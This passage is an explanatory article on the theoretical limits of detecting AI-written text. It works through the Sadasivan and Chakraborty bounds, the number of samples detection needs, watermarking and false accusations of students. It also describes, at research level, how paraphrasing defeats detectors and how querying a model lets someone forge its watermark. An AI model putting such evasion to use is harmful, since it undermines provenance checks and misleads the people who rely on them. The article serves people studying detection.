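# On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection: the sample-complexity argument

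## The dispute over whether AI text can be detected

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from human writing to produce text like it. Teachers, publishers and social network operators want to tell this text from human writing, and in the spring of 2023 two groups at the University of Maryland gave opposite answers on whether they can. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) concluded from a theorem that even the best possible detector does little better than guessing once a language model is good enough. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) challenged that theorem in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, arguing that detection is almost always possible if one can collect enough text from the same source. The only exception they allowed was a machine that produces every possible text with exactly the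 probability that humans do.

Vinu Sankar Sadasivan, Aounon Kumar, Sriram Balasubramanian, Wenxiao Wang and Soheil Feizi posted their preprint on March 17, 2023. In their experiments, rewording machine text with a second program defeated a range of detectors, and people could forge the watermarks (hidden statistical patterns) that a developer might put into a model's output. They also presented a theorem, and Souradip Chakraborty, Amrit Singh Bedi, Sicheng Zhu, Bang An, Dinesh Manocha and Furong Huang posted a reply to it on April 10. The reply reached its third version that October. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024) published the final text in July 2024 at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, with "Position" added before the old title, a label ICML puts on papers that argue for a view. Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) revised their paper for longer and published it in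 the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with a new subtitle about stress testing detectors under attack.

The University of Maryland's article *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* (May 30, 2023) presented the views of Feizi and Huang, both then assistant professors of computer science at the university. Feizi said that, in theory, nobody can ever reliably tell whether a human or an AI wrote a random sentence, because the two kinds of text have such similar distributions: "There is an upper bound on our detectors that fundamentally limits them." Huang agreed that current detectors were imperfect but expected them to improve in "a constant arms race" with the models. Bedi suggested giving detectors whole paragraphs or documents instead of a phrase or a sentence.

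Feizi was talking about one sentence and Bedi about many, so both could be right. The article blurs this a little because Huang and Chakraborty also spoke of giving detectors more samples to *learn from*. More training data may well improve a detector, but the argument in their paper is about how much text from the unknown author the detector has when it decides. That argument assumes the best possible detector, which more training could not improve.

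The two professors agreed more on practical matters than their papers suggest. Feizi thought safeguards needed to be harder to break, but not foolproof, and recommended secondary checks such as verified phone numbers on social media accounts. Huang thought a single mistake was no reason to give up on a detector. Both expected detection to improve by using images and video along with text.

### Errors, scores and distance

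In both papers, a detector is a rule that scores a sample of text, which can be a sentence, a post or a document, and classifies it as machine-written if the score reaches some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written samples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written samples that it flags. An essay that a student wrote unaided is a false positive if a detector flags it and the student is accused of using ChatGPT. Feizi gave the example of a detector that classified the U.S. Constitution as AI-written.

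As a worked example, suppose that every text is the closing line of an e-mail and that only four such lines exist. Let m be the probability that the machine picks a given line, and h the probability that a human does. The numbers are made up. The last three columns show the results when the detector flags the line in that row and every line above it.

| Closing line | m | h | True positive rate | False positive rate | False positive rate plus share of machine texts missed |
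|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best regards | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Kind regards | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Thanks | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Cheers | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With each step down the table, the detector catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human text. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, producing the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a random machine text above a random human one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, a machine's "Best regards" scores higher than every human line except another "Best regards", so its probability of outscoring a random human line is 0.95,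 counting ties as half. Adding up the four cases, each weighted by m, gives an AUROC of 0.75.

The dispute depends on the total variation distance between m and h, or TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that m and h give to any set of texts. In this example, the pair of "regards" lines has the largest difference. The machine writes one or the other 70% of the time and humans do so 30% of the time, so TV is 0.4. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common.

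### A ceiling on every detector

The bound that Sadasivan and colleagues derived follows in three short steps.

Take any detector at any threshold. All that matters about it is the set of texts it flags; call this set A. Its false positive rate is h(A), and the share of machine texts it misses is 1 − m(A). The two errors therefore add up to 1 − (m(A) − h(A)). By the definition of TV, the difference m(A) − h(A) can never be larger than TV, and so

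false positive rate + share missed ≥ 1 − TV.

This is Le Cam's lemma, named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Chakraborty and colleagues restate it with a proof that the likelihood-ratio detector, which flags a text whenever m gives it at least as high a probability as h does, always meets the limit exactly. It does so because it flags every text that adds to the difference m(A) − h(A) and none that subtract from it. In the table it flags the two "regards" lines, and its errors come to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is 1 − 0.4. The detector requires both distributions, and nobody has them for real writing.

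The share missed is just 1 minus the true positive rate. Substituting that and rearranging gives

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV,

with the obvious proviso that the true positive rate can't exceed 1.

The last step is geometry. The ROC curve lives in a square with sides of length 1. By the inequality just given, it has to stay on or below a line that leaves the left edge at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees, and reaches the top of the square where the false positive rate is 1 − TV. What lies out of reach is the triangle in the top left corner, with two sides of length 1 − TV and an area of (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting the triangle from the square leaves

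AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The formula gives an upper limit, which even the best detector may not reach. In the e-mail example, the limit is 0.82 and the best detector gets 0.75. But Sadasivan and colleagues showed that the limit can be reached, by constructing a suitable machine distribution for a given human one. In one pair of distributions that reaches it, most texts are equally likely to come from either source, and a few are written only by the machine or only by humans.

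With a TV of 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. Chakraborty and colleagues round this limit to 0.6 and use the case as their example of a hard problem. The limit rises to 0.68 with a TV of 0.2 and to 0.875 with a TV of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55.

AUROC can overstate how useful a detector is, though, because it averages over thresholds that no school could use. Suppose a university accepts falsely accusing 1% of honest students. The inequality for the true positive rate then means it can catch at most 11% of machine-written essays when TV is 0.1, and at most 51% when TV is 0.5. Catching 90% requires a TV of at least 0.89. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.875 may miss half of the machine-written essays at that false-positive rate.

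### Whether better models bring the distance down

The proof does not depend on how a detector works, so the ceiling also applies to detectors that nobody has built yet. The proof is also not specific to language models. It ties detection to TV, which has to be measured for any actual model. Feizi's pessimism therefore also needs the empirical premise that the distance between model text and human text shrinks toward zero as language models improve. This premise is somewhat plausible, since the models learn by imitating human text and a better imitator should produce text closer to the original.

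As evidence, Sadasivan and colleagues reported two experiments in which better models had a lower total variation distance (TV). In the first, they trained small LSTMs, an older type of neural network than the one in today's language models, on synthetic text. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Sadasivan and colleagues simplified the GPT-2 comparison by merging the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, into five groups and comparing sequences of groups. With the full vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token passages, too many to estimate a probability for each. Grouping the tokens reduces this to fewer than ten million sequences.

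But merging discards information, so it can lower the distance but never raise it. In the e-mail example, grouping "Best regards" with "Cheers" and "Kind regards" with "Thanks" lowers TV from 0.4 to 0, because the machine and the humans then use each group exactly half the time. The GPT-2 comparison therefore gives a lower limit on the true TV, while the pessimistic argument needs an upper limit. A falling lower limit is suggestive at best, and Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the true TV is very hard to estimate. The evidence is also dated, because GPT-2 only continued a given text, was far weaker than current models, and had none of the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

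Chakraborty and colleagues doubt the premise on other grounds. They think people write so differently from one another that matching the human distribution exactly would be very difficult. They also point out that a model can improve without writing more like a human. A good writing assistant for people with moderate English may well produce a "better (and different)" distribution of text from the human one, in which case progress would make detection easier. This seems plausible when nobody is trying to hide the assistant's use, but the argument is weaker against someone who wants to evade detection, because that person has every reason to push m toward h.

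Both groups have softened their claims over time. In their March 2023 abstract, Sadasivan and colleagues announced a "theoretical impossibility result". In their January 2025 version, they put the same theorem under the heading of hardness, and in the journal abstract they write of "the fundamental challenges of reliable detection". Chakraborty and colleagues still stated in a boxed message in October 2023 that detection "should be always possible". In their ICML abstract, they acknowledge that detection gets harder as machine text approaches human quality, but maintain that it remains possible with enough text.

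The theorem is better described as a hardness result than an impossibility result. Whenever the total variation distance (TV) between the human and AI text distributions is above zero, the upper bound on AUROC is above 1/2, and the likelihood-ratio detector also achieves an AUROC above 1/2. Detection is strictly impossible only when TV is exactly zero, which is the exception Chakraborty and colleagues make. They accept the bound and apply it to n samples from one source taken together, for which TV approaches 1 as n grows.

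## The theorem on how many samples detection needs

Chakraborty and colleagues consider cases like a Twitter account that may belong to a person or a bot. An investigator may learn almost nothing from one post, but the account has hundreds, and if a single source wrote them all, the investigator can judge them together. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey of detection methods, likewise recommends joining several social media posts by the same author when each is too short to judge alone.

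Suppose the posts are independent samples, meaning that once the investigator knows the source, one post doesn't help predict the next. The probability of the whole collection is then the product of the probabilities of its posts, taken from m if a machine wrote them and from h if a human did. The single-sample argument, including the ceiling on AUROC, still holds with these two joint distributions in place of m and h. Only the distance between the distributions, TV, changes. In the e-mail example, TV is 0.4 for the closing line of one e-mail, 0.5 for two e-mails from the same sender, and 0.61 for three.

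As n grows, the joint TV approaches 1 exponentially fast:

1 − TV of n samples ≈ exp(−nC),

give or take factors that matter less and less in the long run. The rate C is the Chernoff information between m and h, named after the statistician Herman Chernoff. To find it, take the sum

Σ m(s)^λ · h(s)^(1−λ)

over all texts s, choose the λ between 0 and 1 that makes the sum smallest, and take minus the natural logarithm of the result. If m and h are identical, the sum is 1 for every λ, so C is 0 and extra samples are useless. If they have no text in common, the sum is 0 and C is infinite. In the e-mail example the smallest sum is 0.89, at λ = 1/2, so each further e-mail eventually removes about 11% of what still separates TV from 1.

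### The proof by counting

Computing C requires knowing both distributions in full. Theorem 1 in the paper's October 2023 version has a short proof and needs only the single-sample distance δ = TV(m, h).

The definition of TV guarantees a set A of texts that the machine produces with probability exactly δ higher than humans do. Let p be the probability that a human text falls in A, so the probability for a machine text is p + δ. The detector takes n posts from an account and counts how many fall in A. The average count is pn for a human account and (p + δ)n for a machine account. The detector classifies the account as a machine if its count is above the midpoint, (p + δ/2)n.

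Either kind of account lands on the wrong side only if its count strays from its average by at least nδ/2. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, a standard limit on how far a count of independent events strays from its average, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−nδ²/2). The detector therefore catches machine accounts at a rate of at least 1 − exp(−nδ²/2) and wrongly flags human ones at a rate of at most exp(−nδ²/2). The joint TV is at least as large as the difference between the two rates, so

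TV of n samples ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−nδ²/2).

For example, suppose that 45% of human posts and 55% of machine posts fall in A. The expected count in A for 1,000 posts is 450 if they are human and 550 if they are machine, and the cut is at 500. Each error has a probability of at most exp(−5), or 0.7%, so the joint TV is at least 0.98, compared with 0.1 for a single post.

To get from TV to AUROC, the paper substitutes this bound into the ceiling formula, 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which becomes 1 − 2 exp(−nδ²). Requiring this to reach a target AUROC of ε gives

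n ≥ (1/δ²) ln(2/(1 − ε)).

With δ = 0.1 and a target of 0.95, that is 369 samples.

### What the proof supports

The corrections in this part and the next are original analysis, not published criticism of the paper.

Theorem 1 states the result as n = Ω((1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε))). The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times", so as written the theorem gives a number of samples that detection *needs*. The proof gives a number that is *enough*, for which the usual symbol is O. The stated bound holds as a minimum for the hardest pairs of distributions with a given δ, but not for every pair. Some machines can be detected with far fewer samples, as an example below shows.

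The step from TV to AUROC also has a gap, because the proof treats the best detector as if it always reached the ceiling. A large TV guarantees only that the likelihood-ratio detector has one threshold where its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by TV. That threshold corresponds to a point on the ROC plot at height TV above the diagonal. The detector's curve lies on or above the straight lines joining that point to the two ends of the diagonal, so its AUROC is at least the area under those lines, which is (1 + TV)/2. In the e-mail example, this lower bound is 0.7, the actual AUROC is 0.75, and the ceiling is 0.82.

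At 369 samples, the counting bound gives a joint TV of at least 0.68, which on its own is compatible with an AUROC as low as 0.84. Using the lower bound on AUROC instead of the upper bound changes the requirement to n ≥ (2/δ²) ln(1/(1 − ε)), or about 600 samples, which is the safe figure to draw from the paper's own argument.

369 samples are enough, but showing this takes a different proof. AUROC compares a random machine account with a random human one, so no fixed cutoff is needed, and it is enough to compare how many posts each account has in A. If the posts of the two accounts are paired one to one, then in any pair the machine's post alone falls in A with probability a = (p + δ)(1 − p), and the human's alone with probability b = p(1 − p − δ), so a − b = δ. Chernoff's method then bounds the probability that the machine account fails to come out ahead by (1 − (√a − √b)²)ⁿ. Since √a +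 √b can't exceed 1, √a − √b is at least δ, and the bound is at most exp(−nδ²). An AUROC of ε therefore takes at most (1/δ²) ln(1/(1 − ε)) samples, which is 300 in the example. The paper's formula therefore gives a sufficient number of samples, though slightly more than necessary.

The paper's October 2023 abstract referred to "precise sample complexity bounds". The ICML abstract uses the more modest phrase "guidelines on the required text data quantity", which describes these numbers better.

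### Why the distance alone does not fix the number

Two machines can have the same δ but take very different numbers of samples to detect, as two made-up cases with δ = 0.1 show.

In one example, every text is a coin toss that lands heads 45% of the time for the human and 55% for the machine. A single toss is weak evidence, and reaching an AUROC of 0.95 takes about 135 tosses. That is close to the most that any pair with this δ can require, because a detector can always treat a text as a coin toss by recording only whether it falls in A.

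In the other, the machine writes exactly as humans do 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time it writes something no human ever would. A single such text is enough to identify the machine. The detector has to guess only if none of the n samples is such a text, which happens with probability 0.9ⁿ. The AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.9ⁿ/2, which reaches 0.95 after 22 samples.

| Case | AUROC of 0.95, δ = 0.1 | AUROC of 0.95, δ = 0.01 | Both errors at most 1%, δ = 0.1 | Both errors at most 1%, δ = 0.01 |
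|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for any pair of distributions | 300 | 30,000 | 920 | 92,000 |
| Slightly different coins | 135 | 13,500 | 540 | 54,000 |
| Texts no human would write | 22 | 230 | 44 | 460 |

When δ falls by a factor of ten, detection takes a hundred times as many samples for the coins but only ten times as many for the machine with the telltale texts.

A different measure, the Hellinger distance, captures this. Its square is

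H² = ½ Σ (√m(s) − √h(s))² = 1 − Σ √(m(s)h(s)),

again summed over all texts. The last sum is the one from the Chernoff information with λ set to 1/2. It has the convenient property that for n independent samples it is simply raised to the nth power, so the joint distance follows at once from the single-sample one. TV has no such rule, which is why the proof of Theorem 1 has to go through counting.

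Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study the general problem of deciding which of two known distributions produced a set of samples. If the two sources are equally likely beforehand and not too far apart, the number of samples needed for a small error is of the order of

ln(1/error) / H².

This many samples is both necessary and sufficient, up to constant factors that do not depend on the distributions. They trace the first explicit statement of the result to 2002 work by Ziv Bar-Yossef and think it was probably well known before then. The Chernoff information is of the same order as H², so it could replace H² in the bound.

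For a given δ, H² can lie anywhere from about δ²/2 to δ. The coins are near the bottom of this range, with an H² of 0.005, while the machine with the telltale texts has an H² of 0.051. The number of samples needed therefore lies between the order of 1/δ and the order of 1/δ², and the paper's formula gives the pessimistic end, 1/δ². Where real language models fall in this range has to be measured. A chatbot that occasionally produces a phrase nobody would write is much easier to catch than one that uses every common word a little too often, even if both have the same TV distance from human writing.

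Even H² does not determine how many samples are needed when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as it is in a school. Pensia and colleagues point out that swapping the two distributions can then change the answer. Suppose a university wants to catch at least 90% of machine writers while accusing at most one honest student in 10,000. If the machine writes something no human would 10% of the time, 22 samples are enough, and the false positive rate is zero. If instead humans write something the machine never would 10% of the time, the detector must flag anyone whose samples include no such text, so the false positive rate is 0.9ⁿ. Getting this down to one in 10,000 takes 88 samples, even though TV and H² are the same in both versions.

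### The price of a small gap

The counting bound limits both errors to 1% once n reaches (2/δ²) ln 100, which is about 920 samples at δ = 0.1 and 92,000 at δ = 0.01. A busy account might have 920 posts, but very few accounts have 92,000, and no student hands in that many essays. These figures are upper limits on the number of samples needed, but the coin example shows that the true number can be more than half as large.

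The required number of samples quadruples when the gap δ between the two distributions halves, so the growth is steep but not exponential. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a survey that shares several authors with the paper, write that the number grows "exponentially" as the distributions come to overlap, but the formula printed just above that sentence has δ² in the denominator. The error does fall exponentially as samples accumulate.

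If the gap is too small, the model's developer can widen it. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend watermarking, which moves m away from h and so reduces the number of samples needed. Suppose a secret key divides all possible sentences into two halves that people use equally often, and the model chooses from one half 60% of the time. That half then serves as the set A, with a δ of at least 0.1 however well the model otherwise imitates people. If δ was 0.01 before, the number of samples needed to guarantee 1% errors drops from 92,000 to 920. Whoever holds the key also knows which set to count. Without a watermark, the proof only establishes that a suitable A exists.

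A watermark helps only while it stays in the text. If someone rewords the output, Sadasivan and colleagues' limit on the true positive rate depends on the TV between the reworded text and human text, so rewording may undo much of what the watermark added to δ. Ghosal and colleagues cite experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in which paraphrasing only weakened a watermark, and it became detectable again when the text was long enough. The theorem would lead us to expect this if rewording reduces δ but not to zero.

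### Why both papers can be right

Chakraborty and colleagues fix the gap between m and h and let the number of samples, n, grow. Theorem 1 shows that for any gap, some n is enough for detection. Sadasivan and colleagues in effect fix the amount of text and let the gap shrink.

For any fixed n, some gap δ is too small to detect. Replacing one human post with a machine post changes the probability of any set of collections by at most δ, so replacing all n posts one at a time changes it by at most nδ. The joint TV is therefore at most nδ. With 1,000 posts and a δ of 0.00001, the joint TV is at most 0.01, and no detector can have an AUROC above 0.51.

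Which case holds in practice depends on whether m approaches h faster than investigators can collect text, which neither result establishes. For a single essay or post, investigators often can't collect any more. If a new model has half the δ of the old one, an investigator facing the hardest kind of pair needs four times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, also concludes that the results do not contradict each other. He works with the average of the two error rates, which by Le Cam's lemma is (1 − TV)/2 for the best possible detector. Extra text can't make the best detector worse, because the detector can ignore it. But Schnell notes that this formula alone does not guarantee that the error falls to zero as the text gets longer. That requires further assumptions about how human and machine texts continue to differ. Theorem 1 assumes that the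 samples are independent and that δ stays the same from one sample to the next, which is enough.

### Earlier work

The idea that detection errors fall exponentially with the amount of text predates the 2023 Maryland paper. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) treated detection as a choice between two distributions after seeing n tokens. If the detector holds its false positive rate fixed and the tokens are independent, the share of machine text it misses falls roughly as exp(−nD), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(h/m) over human text. The 2020 paper also gave the bound exp(−nC) for the average error, where C is the same Chernoff information that the Maryland paper uses.

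Their analysis already contained much of what Feizi and Bedi later disputed. D is also the part of a language model's prediction error that better modeling could remove. A model that predicts human text better has a smaller D, so its output is harder to detect at any given length. This is close to Feizi's argument, while Bedi's relies on the factor n in the exponent.

In both the October 2023 and ICML abstracts, Chakraborty and colleagues call their work the "first theoretical substantiation" of OpenAI's earlier finding that detectors do better on longer text. Ghosal and colleagues likewise call the use of Chernoff information novel. Both claims are too strong given the 2020 paper by Varshney and colleagues, which the October 2023 reference list does not include. But Varshney and colleagues described only the rate at which errors fall in the long run, not how many samples a given AUROC takes,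 and they wrote before there was an impossibility argument to answer. Theorem 1 adds an explicit number of samples for a given δ, in the same terms that Sadasivan and colleagues had used to argue that detection was hopeless.

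## Whether the theorem's assumptions hold for real writing

Theorem 1 gives a number of samples sufficient for detection if the samples are independent, one source wrote them all, and the detector knows both m and h. It also treats human writing as a single distribution. Real essays and Twitter accounts violate each of these conditions to some degree. More text sometimes compensates for this and sometimes increases the error.

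### Sentences that depend on one another

Chakraborty and colleagues define n as the number of sentences the detector has to judge. But sentences in one document share a topic, vocabulary and tone, so the tenth usually provides less new evidence than the first. Sadasivan and colleagues raise this objection in an appendix to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*. Chakraborty and colleagues try to address it with Theorem 2 in the October 2023 version of their paper.

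Theorem 2 divides the n sentences into blocks, such as the passages of a document that each treat one topic. Different blocks are independent, but the c_j sentences inside block j depend on one another with strength ρ_j. The definition of ρ treats each sentence as a set of numbers standing for its meaning:

expected next sentence = ρ × (average of the earlier ones) + (1 − ρ) × (expected sentence without them).

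At ρ = 0 the earlier sentences don't shift the expectation at all, and at ρ = 1 they determine it completely. Writing D for the sum of (c_j − 1)ρ_j over all blocks, the theorem puts the number of sentences at the order of

(1/δ²) ln(1/(1 − ε)) + D/δ + √(D ln(1/(1 − ε))/δ³).

When D = 0, this is Theorem 1. Each new block of dependent text adds to D, so the formula has n on both sides, and the increase in required samples due to dependence may not be as moderate as it seems.

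The proof counts the sentences that fall in the set A, as the proof of Theorem 1 does, so ρ must describe that count, not the meaning of the sentences. It then limits each error to 2 exp(−2(nδ/2 − D)²/n), using a bound that holds only if nδ/2 is larger than D. When every block has 10 sentences and the same ρ, D equals 0.9ρn, and the condition becomes δ/2 > 0.9ρ, which does not depend on n. With δ = 0.1, the condition therefore fails at every n once ρ passes about 0.056.

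That is a very weak dependence. When the earlier sentences in a block differ from the norm, the next one differs in the same direction by less than 6% as much, on average. Sentences on one topic probably depend on each other more than that. Even at ρ = 0.03, where the proof still works, the guarantee requires roughly five times as many sentences as it would under independence.

Detection can still work even though this proof fails, because an investigator can count each independent block as one sample. A block contains all the evidence in any one of its sentences, so its TV is at least δ, and Theorem 1 applies to blocks however strongly the sentences inside them depend on each other. At δ = 0.1, 300 blocks are enough for an AUROC of 0.95. With ten sentences per block, that is 3,000 sentences. On Twitter, a block would naturally be a post or a thread, and many accounts have 300 of those.

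It is safest to count a single essay as one sample (n = 1), because all its sentences share an author, a question and a plan. Detection is then still limited by the upper bound for one sample. Sadasivan and colleagues add that a teacher can hardly make a student write several essays for one assignment.

A longer essay may still be easier to judge than a short one, but this isn't guaranteed. Suppose that people and a machine write exactly alike, except that each essay uses either American or British spelling throughout. The machine uses American spelling in 55% of its essays and people in 45% of theirs. After the first word that reveals the spelling, the rest of the essay adds no evidence, so TV stays at 0.1 and the best possible AUROC at 0.55 however long the essay is. Real models make many new choices in the course of an essay, so detection should work better on real text than in this example.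 How much better depends on how many of those choices are independent of earlier ones.

### Accounts that are partly automated

Sadasivan and colleagues also doubt that a bot's posts would all come from the machine "without any human intervention". Suppose a machine writes a fraction π of an account's posts, scattered at random, and a person writes the rest. Each post then has the distribution πm + (1 − π)h, which differs from h by π(m − h), so the gap shrinks from δ to πδ.

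In the worst case the number of samples needed grows as 1/δ², so it rises by a factor of 1/π² when the machine writes only a fraction π of the posts. If the machine writes one post in five, the investigator needs 25 times as many, and guaranteeing 1% errors at δ = 0.1 takes about 23,000 posts instead of about 920. For the machine that produces telltale text 10% of the time, the number rises by a factor of only about 1/π, because each telltale post is still conclusive. Reaching an AUROC of 0.95 then takes 114 posts instead of 22.

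Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, reach the same 1/π² by extending Theorem 2. They are interested in text that a machine wrote entirely but that contains stretches no different from human writing, such as "Thank you for your letter". In four datasets they found sentences that occurred word for word in both the human and the machine texts. For a text in which a share α of the sentences is human-like, the leading term of their formula is

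(1/((1 − α)²δ²)) ln(1/(1 − ε)).

Their proof places the machine-like sentences at the front "without loss of generality", but this does lose generality, because a detector that knew where those sentences were could ignore the others. It would then need only 1/(1 − α) times as many sentences in total, which for α = 0.8 is 5 times as many instead of 25. The practical method that Wu and colleagues propose tries to identify which parts to ignore by repeatedly removing passages that the detector confidently classifies as human and retraining the detector on the rest.

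All this assumes that each sentence or post has one author. Schnell describes writers for whom that is not true: one asks an AI system to correct the grammar of a finished draft, another writes every sentence from an AI outline, and a third rewrites every paragraph of a machine draft. For such texts π has no obvious value, and neither Theorem 1 nor Theorem 2 covers them. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, point out that researchers don't consistently define the text they want to detect. They suspect that disagreements about detectability, including the one with Chakraborty and colleagues, come less from technical differences than from different assumptions about human editing and use. That seems right for classrooms, where a rule may allow grammar correction but forbid drafting. It explains less of the original dispute, in which both groups assumed that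 each text was written either by a human or by a machine.

### A good detector that nobody can find or run

The n in Theorem 1 does not count the examples of known origin needed to build the detector, and that number can be impractically large even when n is small. With the earlier watermark, which favors one secret half of all sentences, someone with the key needs at most 920 sentences to judge a source. Someone without the key faces the same two distributions but, if the division is random, can learn only about the sentences that appear in the examples. To build a detector, that person would have to see a large share of all possible sentences, several times each.

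Real differences between human and machine writing have patterns that can be learned. For example, Sadasivan and colleagues attacked a watermark that favors certain words depending on the previous word. They queried the model a million times and learned enough about which of 181 common words it favored to write watermarked text by hand.

Even a detector that can be described exactly may take too long to run. A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and software then picks one using a pseudorandom number generator, which computes random-looking numbers from a short starting value called the seed. With a 128-bit seed, the model can answer a given prompt in at most 2¹²⁸ ways, or about 3 × 10³⁸. These are a tiny fraction of all possible essays, and a person would almost never happen to write one of them. Sadasivan and colleagues report that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used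 this point against the impossibility argument. The TV between human text and the output of an actual computer is almost 1, so the theoretical ceiling barely limits detectors.

Sadasivan and colleagues reply that the detector in question would have to search through the seeds. They prove that any detector running in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, satisfies

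AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2 + η.

Here TV is the distance for a hypothetical version of the model that makes truly random choices, and η is a negligible correction. If an efficient detector did better, it could distinguish the random number generator's output from truly random numbers, which a good generator is designed to prevent. The result therefore requires a generator of cryptographic quality, which ordinary sampling software does not necessarily use.

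Generating text from a seed also weakens the optimistic theorem. If a model would match human writing perfectly with truly random sampling, the same model run from a seed still differs from h almost completely. Theorem 1 therefore implies excellent detection from very few texts, yet no efficient detector can do noticeably better than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues make an exception only when m exactly equals h, which is too narrow for efficient detectors.

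*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a result that partly supports the possibility that ordinary training could produce such a model. The result is for recurrent neural networks, which process text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. It uses a "distinguisher", a small network that takes the beginning of a document and the next k tokens and classifies those tokens as coming from the training text or from the model. The distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it classifies tokens as training text when they come from the training text and when they come from the model, averaged over positions in the document.

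The proof uses any successful distinguisher to build a better model. If a distinguisher has advantage a, lowering the probability of the continuations it identifies as the model's reduces the model's average prediction loss by at least a²/(4k) per token. A slightly larger network can make this correction. So if training a slightly larger network to the lowest possible loss brings almost no improvement, no distinguisher of the given size can have had much of an advantage, whatever method it uses.

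This theorem supports Feizi's side better than the GPT-2 measurements do, because it covers every test up to a certain size, but it has large gaps. The model has to be bigger than the distinguisher, so the theorem doesn't cover a detector bigger than the model. The proof assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, and its upper bound on the model's running time grows faster than exponentially with k. The theorem also compares the model with its training text, but companies train chat assistants further in ways that move their output away from that text. Finally, the theorem can still leave an advantage of 0.01 per passage, which is enough for an investigator with tens of thousands of independent passages.

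### When the human distribution is many distributions

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the variety among human writers helps detection, but it makes detection harder for a teacher looking at one essay. The teacher doesn't know how this student writes, and some students may write much like the machine.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, works out what this costs. Let each student have a distribution of their own, and let β be the detector's true positive rate. The inequality behind the ceiling applies to each student separately, so the false positive rate for a given student is at least β minus the TV between that student's writing and the machine's. If a share w of students lies within a distance δ of the machine, each of them has a false positive rate of at least β − δ. The other students' rates can't be below zero, so the average over all students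 is at least

w(β − δ).

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within 0.05 of the machine, and the detector catches 80% of machine text. It must therefore flag at least 0.80 − 0.05 = 75% of those students' honest essays. That makes at least 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5% of all honest work on average, even if it never flags the other students.

A university could instead insist that no student face a false positive rate above 1%. Then β can be at most 0.01 plus the distance between the machine's writing and the closest student's. If that distance is 0.05, the detector catches at most 6% of machine-written essays.

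Garland stresses that these inputs are illustrative and were picked to give error rates like those in published tests. Nobody has measured w or δ. Garland argues that an overlap of 5–20% is plausible at diverse universities, partly because detectors have wrongly flagged so many essays by non-native writers. That evidence is weak, since a bad detector flags essays that a better one would clear. The values also vary with the task, because a 500-word summary of a set article leaves students and machines less room to differ than a personal reflection does.

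Garland suggests, among other remedies, collecting several texts from each student or building a profile of their writing over time. How well this works depends on where the overlap comes from. If a student's own writing is within a TV of 0.05 of the machine's, ten independent essays have a joint TV of at most 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40. With those ten essays, the minimum average in the example falls from 7.5% to 4%. Bringing it to zero takes 32 essays.

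Several texts from the same source help much more when students resemble the machine only as a group. Suppose half the students always use American spelling and half always use British, while the machine picks one at random for each essay. The spelling in a single essay can't distinguish a student from the machine. But across five essays, the machine will mix the two spellings 15 times out of 16, and no student ever will. Human variety helps detection here, as Chakraborty and colleagues hoped, even though m equals h for any single text. A user can defeat this method by telling the model to stick to one style.

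More text can also make a false accusation more likely. In the earlier example, 45% of human posts and 55% of machine posts fell in A, and the detector's threshold was 500 posts in A out of 1,000. If 55% of one person's posts fall in A, the detector will flag that person's account at least 99% of the time, and this rate rises with more posts. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each post in a human account comes from a new, randomly chosen person.

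An investigator could guard against this by comparing the machine with each plausible kind of writer separately, and flagging an account only if the machine fits its posts better in every comparison. With K kinds of writer, all at a distance of at least δ from the machine, the counting proof shows that (2/δ²) ln(100K) posts are enough to keep both error rates to 1%. At δ = 0.05 that is about 3,700 posts for one kind and 9,200 for a thousand kinds. The number of posts needed depends much more on the distance to the nearest kind than on how many kinds there are. The investigator also has to know the distribution of every kind.

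### Non-native writers of English

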